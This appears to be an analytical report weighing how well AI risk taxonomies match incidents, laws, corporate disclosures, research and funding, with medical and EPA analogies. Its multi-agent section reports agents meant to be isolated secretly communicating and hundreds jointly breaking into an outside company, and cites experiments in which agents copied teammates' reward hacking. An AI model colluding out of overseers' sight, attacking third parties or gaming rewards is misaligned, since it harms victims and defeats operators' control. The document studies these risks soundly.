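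More than a third of taxonomies list environmental harm, and the experts in the 2026 survey put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%. Yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page on harm severity reports only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Incident records can miss harm that comes from routine operation, such as a data centre's electricity use. Giudici and colleagues propose ranking harms by a Gini index, which measures how unevenly something is distributed, and environmental harm ranks among the highest. This ranking is hard to use for setting priorities, because a high index may only reflect that nearly every incident got the lowest environmental score.

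War is another harm that is hard to divide into separate incidents. One expert quoted in Thompson's slides estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Even the low end of that range is out of proportion to the six incidents that the AI Incident Database had under cyberattacks and weapons.

Other harms go unrecorded because nobody can trace them to AI. A woman turned down for a flat may never learn that software scored her application, and a man who sends money to a stranger may not know that the stranger's photographs were synthetic. Even when a reporter knows that AI played a part, it is often unclear who was responsible for the system. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named company or other organisation responsible in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents in their pool.

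Competitive dynamics is the extreme case of a cause that incident records miss. If a company rushes out a driving system to beat a competitor and the car hits a cyclist, reporters will describe the crash, and a coder who must pick one subdomain will probably pick lack of robustness. Taxonomy entries are also limited to one subdomain each, so the incident count and the coverage count for competitive dynamics are probably both too low. Agreement between the two counts is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

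The codebook that Allmendinger and colleagues used also limits whom coders can record as a victim. The list includes people, organisations, animals and ecosystems, so it covers harm to animals, which the repository's headings do not. Because AI systems are not on the list, a coder could file an event under AI welfare as a type of risk but could not record the system as the one harmed. Few or no incidents under that heading would therefore be no evidence about whether AI systems suffer.

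### Harms that have not happened yet

No incident database contains an AI disaster that killed a million people. A simple statistical rule, the rule of three, measures how much reassurance this absence can provide.

Suppose disasters of some kind occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5%:

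e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ*T* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and **λ ≈ 3 ÷ *T***

After ten years without a disaster, the upper limit on the disaster rate at 95% confidence is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years would be 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. If each disaster killed a million people, the expected toll would be 300,000 a year. The record is also compatible with a rate of zero, so it can't show whether the risk is negligible or severe.

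The calculation shows that ten quiet years can't exclude a rate of 0.3, not that this rate is likely. It may be more useful to ask how far the record shifts the odds between two definite views. The highest chance of catastrophe that the experts gave for any hazard was 21.5% over five years. If that had been the chance of a million deaths in each five-year period, a quiet decade would still have had a probability of 0.785 × 0.785, or 62%. If the risk had been practically zero, a quiet decade would have been nearly certain. The record therefore shifts the odds by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.6, towards the view that the risk is practically zero.

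Even this overstates the evidence, because the rate has not been constant. The AI systems of 2016 could not have helped anyone design a pathogen, so the years without a disaster before capable systems existed are not evidence about the danger from those systems. If the relevant systems have existed for two years, *T* is 2 and the limit rises to 1.5 disasters a year, which is too high to be a constraint. Lowering the limit to 1% a year would take 300 years without a disaster.

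The rule is far more useful for harms with many opportunities to occur. If a fleet of self-driving cars covers 300 million miles without killing anyone, its death rate is probably below one per 100 million miles, a figure that an insurer or a regulator could use. Incident records are informative about frequent harms, provided that people report them, but they provide almost no information about rare disasters. Since a rare disaster can account for most of a hazard's expected harm, a lack of recorded incidents is poor evidence that taxonomies were wrong to list that hazard.

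### Multi-agent risks as a test case

There was also almost no data on multi-agent risks until recently, when two pieces of evidence appeared within a few months. Only five of the 74 taxonomies (7%) list these risks. The AI Incident Database's version of the MIT scheme has no category for them among its 23 subdomains, so its counts could not have included any.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In November, Sumer Vaid published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, a set of 17 experiments with about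 20,000 agents. Of the agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it.

The break-in shows that agents can coordinate against their operators' wishes even when no experiment was designed to produce that result, and that the victim can be an outside company. It is weak evidence of how often this will happen. One event in one year is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average rate from about one in 40 years to five or six a year. Vaid's experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect because they varied what the agents saw. But they took place in a controlled setting and harmed nobody, so there would be no reason to include them in an incident database.

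News reports alone would also have given a poor account of the break-in. A journalist can find out that somebody broke into a company, but needs access to the agents' messages to find out that hundreds of them planned it together. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had argued a year earlier that incident reporting relies too much on public information, which leaves out records such as an agent's written reasoning.

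Even with that information, a coder might not count the break-in as a multi-agent risk. In Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook, it fits both that category, defined as harm from interaction between several AI agents, and AI pursuing its own goals, defined as a system acting against its operators' intent in pursuit of an objective. The codebook's rules for close calls don't cover this choice. A coder who chose the second category would add the break-in to a hazard that 47% of taxonomies already list.

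That weakens the charge that the taxonomies were wrong. An author who warned in 2022 about AI systems acting against their users' wishes had described much of what happened in July 2026, but had not foreseen that the systems would act as a group. Most of the documents also date from 2023 or earlier, when few people used AI agents, so it would be unfair to fault a list of chatbot harms for omitting a conspiracy among 1,200 agents.

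A document's age does not fully excuse leaving out the hazard, however. Two taxonomies had already listed it in 2024, yet 13 of the 18 documents that entered the repository in 2025 omitted it. The omission is reasonable in a benchmark for testing one model at a time, but by then it was harder to justify in a list meant to cover all the risks of advanced AI.

Most of the lists are therefore better described as merely old. Newer official documents already cover multi-agent risks. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), published in July, lists multi-agent stability as one of ten principles for managing AI agents. In August, the Australian government published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which is entirely about the subject. Both appeared so soon after the break-in that work on them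 had probably started before it.

Both documents are specifically about agents, so they can't show how common the hazard has become in general taxonomies. A fairer test would use only broad taxonomies written after July 2026 and compare the share that list multi-agent risks with the 28% of 2025 entries that do. If the share stays near 28%, the taxonomies' age will no longer explain why so many omit these risks.

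## Laws, research and spending compared with coverage

Few taxonomies list multi-agent risks, but two official documents dealt with them in the summer of 2026. A rarely listed hazard can therefore attract effort, contrary to premise 2 of the argument from rarity to neglect. Testing that premise properly requires a measure of effort for every hazard, and no single measure covers them all. The available evidence comes from laws, company documents, research papers and a few facts about grants.

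### Laws and other governance documents

The best data on laws come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* sorts more than 1,000 of these documents, from a March 2026 snapshot, by the repository's 24 subdomains. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains that the team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do the sorting after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents.

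The model gives each document a score from 1 to 3 on each subdomain. A 1 means no mention, a 2 means a few sentences without specific measures, and a 3 means detailed measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The document has to address the risk itself, so a bill that creates an oversight office doesn't count under governance failure unless it also explains how oversight might fail.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that, across the whole archive, the most covered subdomains were AI system security, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for the 684 federal documents in the archive that were active between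 January 2020 and January 2026. The table lists some of these counts beside the document shares from Slattery and colleagues' grid.

| Subdomain | Share of taxonomies | Share of federal documents | Federal documents with detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 34% | 49% | 73 of 332 |
| Governance failure | 27% | 39% | 107 of 267 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 53% | 38% | 71 of 261 |
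| Competitive dynamics | 19% | 37% | 41 of 251 |
| Privacy | 55% | 27% | 48 of 184 |
| Lack of transparency | 30% | 24% | 72 of 163 |
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 13% | 37 of 87 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 47% | 6% | 10 of 38 |
| Environmental harm | 36% | 6% | 2 of 38 |
| Power centralization | 39% | 3% | 1 of 21 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 31% | 2% | 0 of 16 |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 1% | 1 of 9 |
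| AI welfare | 3% | 0% | – |

The apparent link between laws and taxonomy coverage depends largely on two subdomains, AI welfare and multi-agent risks. The five subdomains that the archive covers most have an average document share of 40%, and the five it covers least, which include these two, average 23%. The other three in the least-covered group average 36%, slightly above the average for all subdomains.

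Across all 24 subdomains, too, the number of taxonomies that list a hazard gives little indication of how many federal documents mention it. The rank correlation between the two counts is about 0.23, and it falls to zero without the two rarest hazards, AI welfare and multi-agent risks. Of the 11 subdomains that an above-average number of taxonomies list, five also appear in an above-average number of federal documents, as do five of the other 13.

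The most striking mismatch is competitive dynamics, which ranks 20th in the taxonomies and fourth in the federal documents. However, five out of six documents that mention it give it only a few sentences, and some mentions may not express concern about racing at all. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to classify a document as covering a risk when the document only uses governance language. The model could easily misclassify a bill that urges the United States to stay ahead of China as one about the dangers of a race.

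Other errors in the data matter less. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned against relying on the high rank of "governance failure" because the model did not interpret the term reliably. Leaving that subdomain out raises the correlation to about 0.3, which is still within the range chance could produce. Hung and colleagues' appendix also swaps the descriptions of fraud and cyberattacks. Exchanging the two counts, 160 and 112, moves the correlation from 0.23 to 0.25.

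A larger problem is that AGORA mostly excludes general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, experts rated finance and insurance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 hazards, but only 93 of the 684 federal documents mention the sector. Yet banks are among the most heavily regulated companies in the country, and a bank that lends unfairly breaks the law whether or not software made the decision. The count also gives a narrow bill that never passed the same weight as a major executive order. Hung and colleagues therefore say their figures measure how much attention documents give a hazard, not how well the government controls it.

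### Other sets of governance documents

The results also depend on whose documents are counted. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared reports by AI committees in 18 US states with the taxonomies in the repository's March 2025 version. Some subjects came up at similar rates in both sets. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 61% of the reports and 70% of the taxonomies, and misinformation in 44% and 46%. But none of the reports discussed AI systems that pursue their own goals, while 48% of the taxonomies did. Cyberattacks and weapons appeared in 13% of the reports and 57% of the taxonomies.

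The overall difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). The test for individual subdomains was looser, and about five of the 24 would have passed it by chance. The result for AI systems that pursue their own goals is very unlikely to be one of them. If 48% of state committees had been inclined to raise the subject, the probability that all 18 would omit it is less than one in 100,000. Migineishvili and colleagues also let a passage count under several subdomains, so filing passages under other subdomains can't explain the subject's absence.

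A third collection gives the opposite result for the same hazard. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 well-known laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. Alignment and control had the highest average, 1.04, and economic and systemic risks had the lowest, 0.30. Franklin chose the 21 documents partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, and included the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On alignment and control, Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 and the European Union's AI Act scored 1.3. Much of what has been written to address this hazard is evidently in voluntary company policies, which a count of federal documents doesn't include.

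Franklin concludes that governance follows "institutional capability as opposed to risk magnitude". The link to institutional capability is plausible. Developers already run safety tests, so a policy that requires them is easy to write, while a policy on job losses would involve labour ministries, schools and welfare systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly suggests that lawmakers cover risks that fit existing legal concepts. But Franklin's scores don't measure how large each risk is, so they can't rule out risk magnitude as an influence. The scores are also one person's readings, although Franklin has published the excerpts behind them.

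### What companies acknowledge

Company documents resemble the taxonomies much more closely than federal documents do. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined which of the 24 hazards 200 of the world's largest listed companies had recognised in their public documents. The sample included the 100 largest companies and a random 100 from the next 900. A language model proposed the classifications and people checked them.

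Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The hazards mentioned most often were unfair discrimination (41 companies), cyberattacks and weapons (35), fraud (29), privacy (26) and devaluation of human effort (25). Across all 24 hazards, the number of companies mentioning a hazard had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with its document share, far more than chance would usually produce. Its correlation with the experts' severity ratings was −0.16 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.28).

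This correlation is the strongest support in the data for the idea that coverage tracks what organisations do, but acknowledging a hazard takes very little work. Mentioning biased algorithms in an annual report is closer to listing them in a taxonomy than to having a team test for bias. Companies and taxonomy authors also read the same news and sometimes the same lists. The correlation may therefore show only that hazards mentioned often in one kind of document are also mentioned often in another.

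Whether a company acknowledges a hazard also has little to do with whether it could act on it. The experts thought developers of general-purpose AI had the most responsibility for most hazards, but only two of the 13 developers in the top 100 (15%) acknowledged AI systems that pursue their own goals, while 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination. Companies in vulnerable sectors were somewhat more likely to mention the hazards that threatened them, but most did not mention a given hazard even when the experts had rated their sector extremely vulnerable to it.

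The team had also hoped to match each company's countermeasures to the hazards they were meant to reduce, which would have been a much better measure of effort, but companies gave too little detail. The team could report only that 71 of the 100 companies described some countermeasure. Since 68 acknowledged any of the 24 hazards, at least three described a countermeasure without acknowledging any of them.

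### Research papers, grants and mitigations

Nobody appears to have sorted AI research papers into the 24 subdomains. Existing counts use their own categories, which only partly match the repository's. *Whose Safety?* sorted 2,182 conference papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025 by topic. Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, accounted for 761 papers, or 35%. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together accounted for 28, or 1.3%.

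Taxonomies list the two corresponding subdomains about equally often (22 documents list lack of transparency and 19 list dangerous capabilities), even though the number of papers differs greatly. That difference exaggerates the gap in effort, because one research topic can address several hazards. A method for reading a model's internal states could help a bank explain a loan decision or help a developer catch a model that is deceiving its testers. A count of conference papers would also miss many tests for dangerous capabilities, which companies and government institutes publish as reports.

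Overreliance on AI appears in 32% of taxonomies, close to the average, but two reviews of papers found little research on related harms. *Brainrot* (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from the leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences of 2025. More than 2,000 concerned safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health, such as loss of skills and addiction. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined a separate sample of papers on generative AI. Six papers by companies and 16 by academics were about AI's influence on people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots.

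These figures are good evidence that machine-learning researchers have done little work on overreliance. They are weaker evidence about research as a whole, because psychologists who study how lonely teenagers use chatbots would probably publish in psychology journals. The number of taxonomies that list overreliance would not have suggested either conclusion.

There is even less information on spending. No funder or researcher seems to have published a breakdown of grants across the 24 hazards. A hazard that few taxonomies list can still have a dedicated funder. Five taxonomies list multi-agent risks, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started in 2021 with a $15 million gift, funds work on conflict and cooperation among AI systems and published Hammond and colleagues' report on those risks. Forty-five taxonomies list unfair discrimination, but without spending totals for the two hazards,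 nobody can compare their funding, either in dollars or relative to the harm at stake.

Catalogues of mitigations, or measures against a risk, don't show how much people are doing about each hazard. The largest, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), by members of the same MIT and Queensland team, lists 831 mitigations from 13 documents. It sorts them by kind of action, such as security controls or board oversight, and not by the hazard each one reduces. Even a catalogue sorted by hazard would count a proposal that nobody had adopted the same as one that every developer follows.

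### Power centralization

Twenty-nine taxonomies include power centralization, more than include fraud or environmental harm, and Saeri and colleagues' panel rated it among the five most severe hazards. Yet only 21 of the 684 federal documents mention it, only one of them in detail, and none of the 200 companies acknowledged it.

The contrast is sharpest at Alphabet. Five of the taxonomies that list power centralization come from its subsidiaries Google or Google DeepMind, yet Alphabet was among the 200, and its corporate documents did not acknowledge the hazard. An organisation can evidently publish a taxonomy that lists a hazard without making any corresponding commitment. Franklin's explanation for cases like this is that no company will write binding rules about its own dominance.

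It is harder to decide whether the hazard is neglected. The United States has had competition law since 1890, and courts can use it against a monopoly in any industry, but AGORA would not include that law. The scoring rule could also exclude relevant efforts. A bill that gave universities free computing power would spread access to AI, but it would not count unless it described concentrated power as a risk.

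These objections cover only part of the problem. Competition law deals with companies that exploit a market, but the subdomain also includes a government or small group that uses AI to escape political checks. A company can gain that kind of power without raising prices. Constitutional limits may help, but they were written for officials who need many people's cooperation, and AI could let those officials manage with fewer. If the experts' ratings are even roughly right, power centralization is more likely to be neglected than many hazards that appear in half as many taxonomies. Its severity and the missing laws support that conclusion, although its share of documents suggests the opposite.

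### AI welfare

AI welfare has the lowest count on almost every measure: two taxonomies, no federal documents and none of the 200 companies. Even so, at least one leading developer has acted on it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from 12 November (*Can AI 'feel' pain?*, Business Standard, October 2026). The rule applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

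None of the counts could have detected this. AGORA consists mostly of government documents, and the company study covered only companies that were publicly traded in December 2025, which Anthropic was not. A hazard whose main advocates work at one private company can therefore score zero in both even though someone is working on it.

One rule for users is still little effort, and it doesn't settle whether the hazard is neglected. That depends on whether AI systems can suffer, which neither the taxonomies nor the severity ratings can establish. Some people think even this effort is too much. According to a TechSpot report from December 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, argues that AI systems are not conscious and that training them to believe their welfare matters would make them very hard to control. On that view, extra work on AI welfare would add to another hazard,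 loss of control.

Governments can also pass laws that work against reducing a hazard. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person. A coder could reasonably record that law as covering AI welfare and rights. This would raise the count for effort on the hazard, even though people worried about the treatment of sentient machines would regard the law as a setback.

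### Medical research and the burden of disease

AI has no agreed measure of the harm from each hazard, but medicine has one for diseases, and researchers have compared it with spending. *The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease* (Gross, Anderson and Powe, 1999) compares what the NIH, the main US funder of medical research, spent on each of 29 diseases in 1996 with six measures of harm.

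| Measure of harm in the United States | Relation to research funding |
|---|---|
| New cases per year | None found |
| People living with the disease | None found |
| Days in hospital | None found |
| Deaths | 0.40 |
| Years of life lost | 0.42 |
| Disability-adjusted life years | 0.62 |

The last measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, weighted by how disabling it is. A correlation of 0.62 means the measure accounts for about 38% (0.62²) of the variation in funding. The rest reflects other factors, including scientific opportunity, lobbying, history and chance.

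Funding did not match disease burden any more closely over the following decade, although the Institute of Medicine had advised the NIH in 1998 to give burden more weight. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the analysis with 2006 funding data. Disability-adjusted life years now accounted for 33% of the variation in funding. AIDS received about $2.5 billion more than its burden predicted, and depression about $700 million less. Using the worldwide burden or projections of future burden made little difference.

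The two studies also show that whether a disease looks underfunded can change from one study to the next. Chronic lung disease looked underfunded in both, but conditions that affect babies around birth looked underfunded in 1996 and overfunded in 2006. The assessment also depends on the measure used. Depression directly kills few people but disables many, so it seems a much higher priority when measured by years of healthy life lost than by deaths.

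A disease's share of research funding can differ from its share of the disease burden for reasons other than neglect. Much of the benefit of AIDS research comes from preventing new infections, which a count of current illness leaves out. Some diseases may get less money because scientists have few promising ideas about them.

The figure of 0.62 should not be applied to AI, since it compares one funder's spending in dollars with harm that doctors had counted. Even in medicine, which is unusually favourable because it has one dominant public funder, good statistics and official advice to follow them, spending matched harm only loosely. There is little reason to assume that governments, companies and charities have matched their work on AI to the size of each hazard when none of them can measure it, so a hazard that gets little effort may still be important. The choice of measure is also likely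 to matter at least as much for AI as for medicine, because AI harms range from fraud losses to the weakening of democracy.

### Environmental risks and the agency responsible for them

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers a closer parallel, because it had to compare very different hazards with poor data. For its 1987 report *Unfinished Business*, about 75 of its senior managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems separately by cancer risk, other health effects, damage to nature, and losses such as ruined crops and buildings. They didn't try to combine the four rankings, and they used their own judgement where evidence was lacking.

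They then compared the rankings with the agency's efforts. Indoor radon, indoor air pollution, damage to the ozone layer and global warming ranked fairly high but received little effort. Hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks received a lot, though they ranked medium or low. The agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched its own experts' estimates. The study gave no correlation, so it can't be compared with the medical figures.

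Some of the mismatch arose because Congress had passed laws and set aside money for waste sites, whereas the agency had little authority over the air inside people's homes. Low effort by one body may mean that the job belongs to another, or to nobody. The same caution applies to the 684 federal documents, which leave out states, courts and companies.

A rough version of the agency's exercise is possible for AI. Eight hazards have both published estimates of the chance of catastrophe if current practices continue and counts of federal documents. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.1. With so few hazards, that is compatible with a fairly strong relation in either direction, so it is weak evidence that lawmakers ignore severity.

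Even perfect data could give a low or negative figure, because the agency's experts ranked the risk that remained after existing controls. The AI experts did much the same, since they assumed that governments and companies would continue what they were already doing. Suppose two hazards would each cause 1,000 deaths a year if nobody did anything, and regulators work hard on the first until it causes only 100. An expert who ranks the remaining risk will put the first hazard well below the second, so comparing that ranking with regulators' effort will suggest that they chose the wrong hazard. Yet their effort might have been worthwhile, and stopping it could bring the deaths back. To tell success from misplaced effort, someone would have to estimate how much harm each hazard would cause without the existing laws and research, and the AI survey did not include that question.
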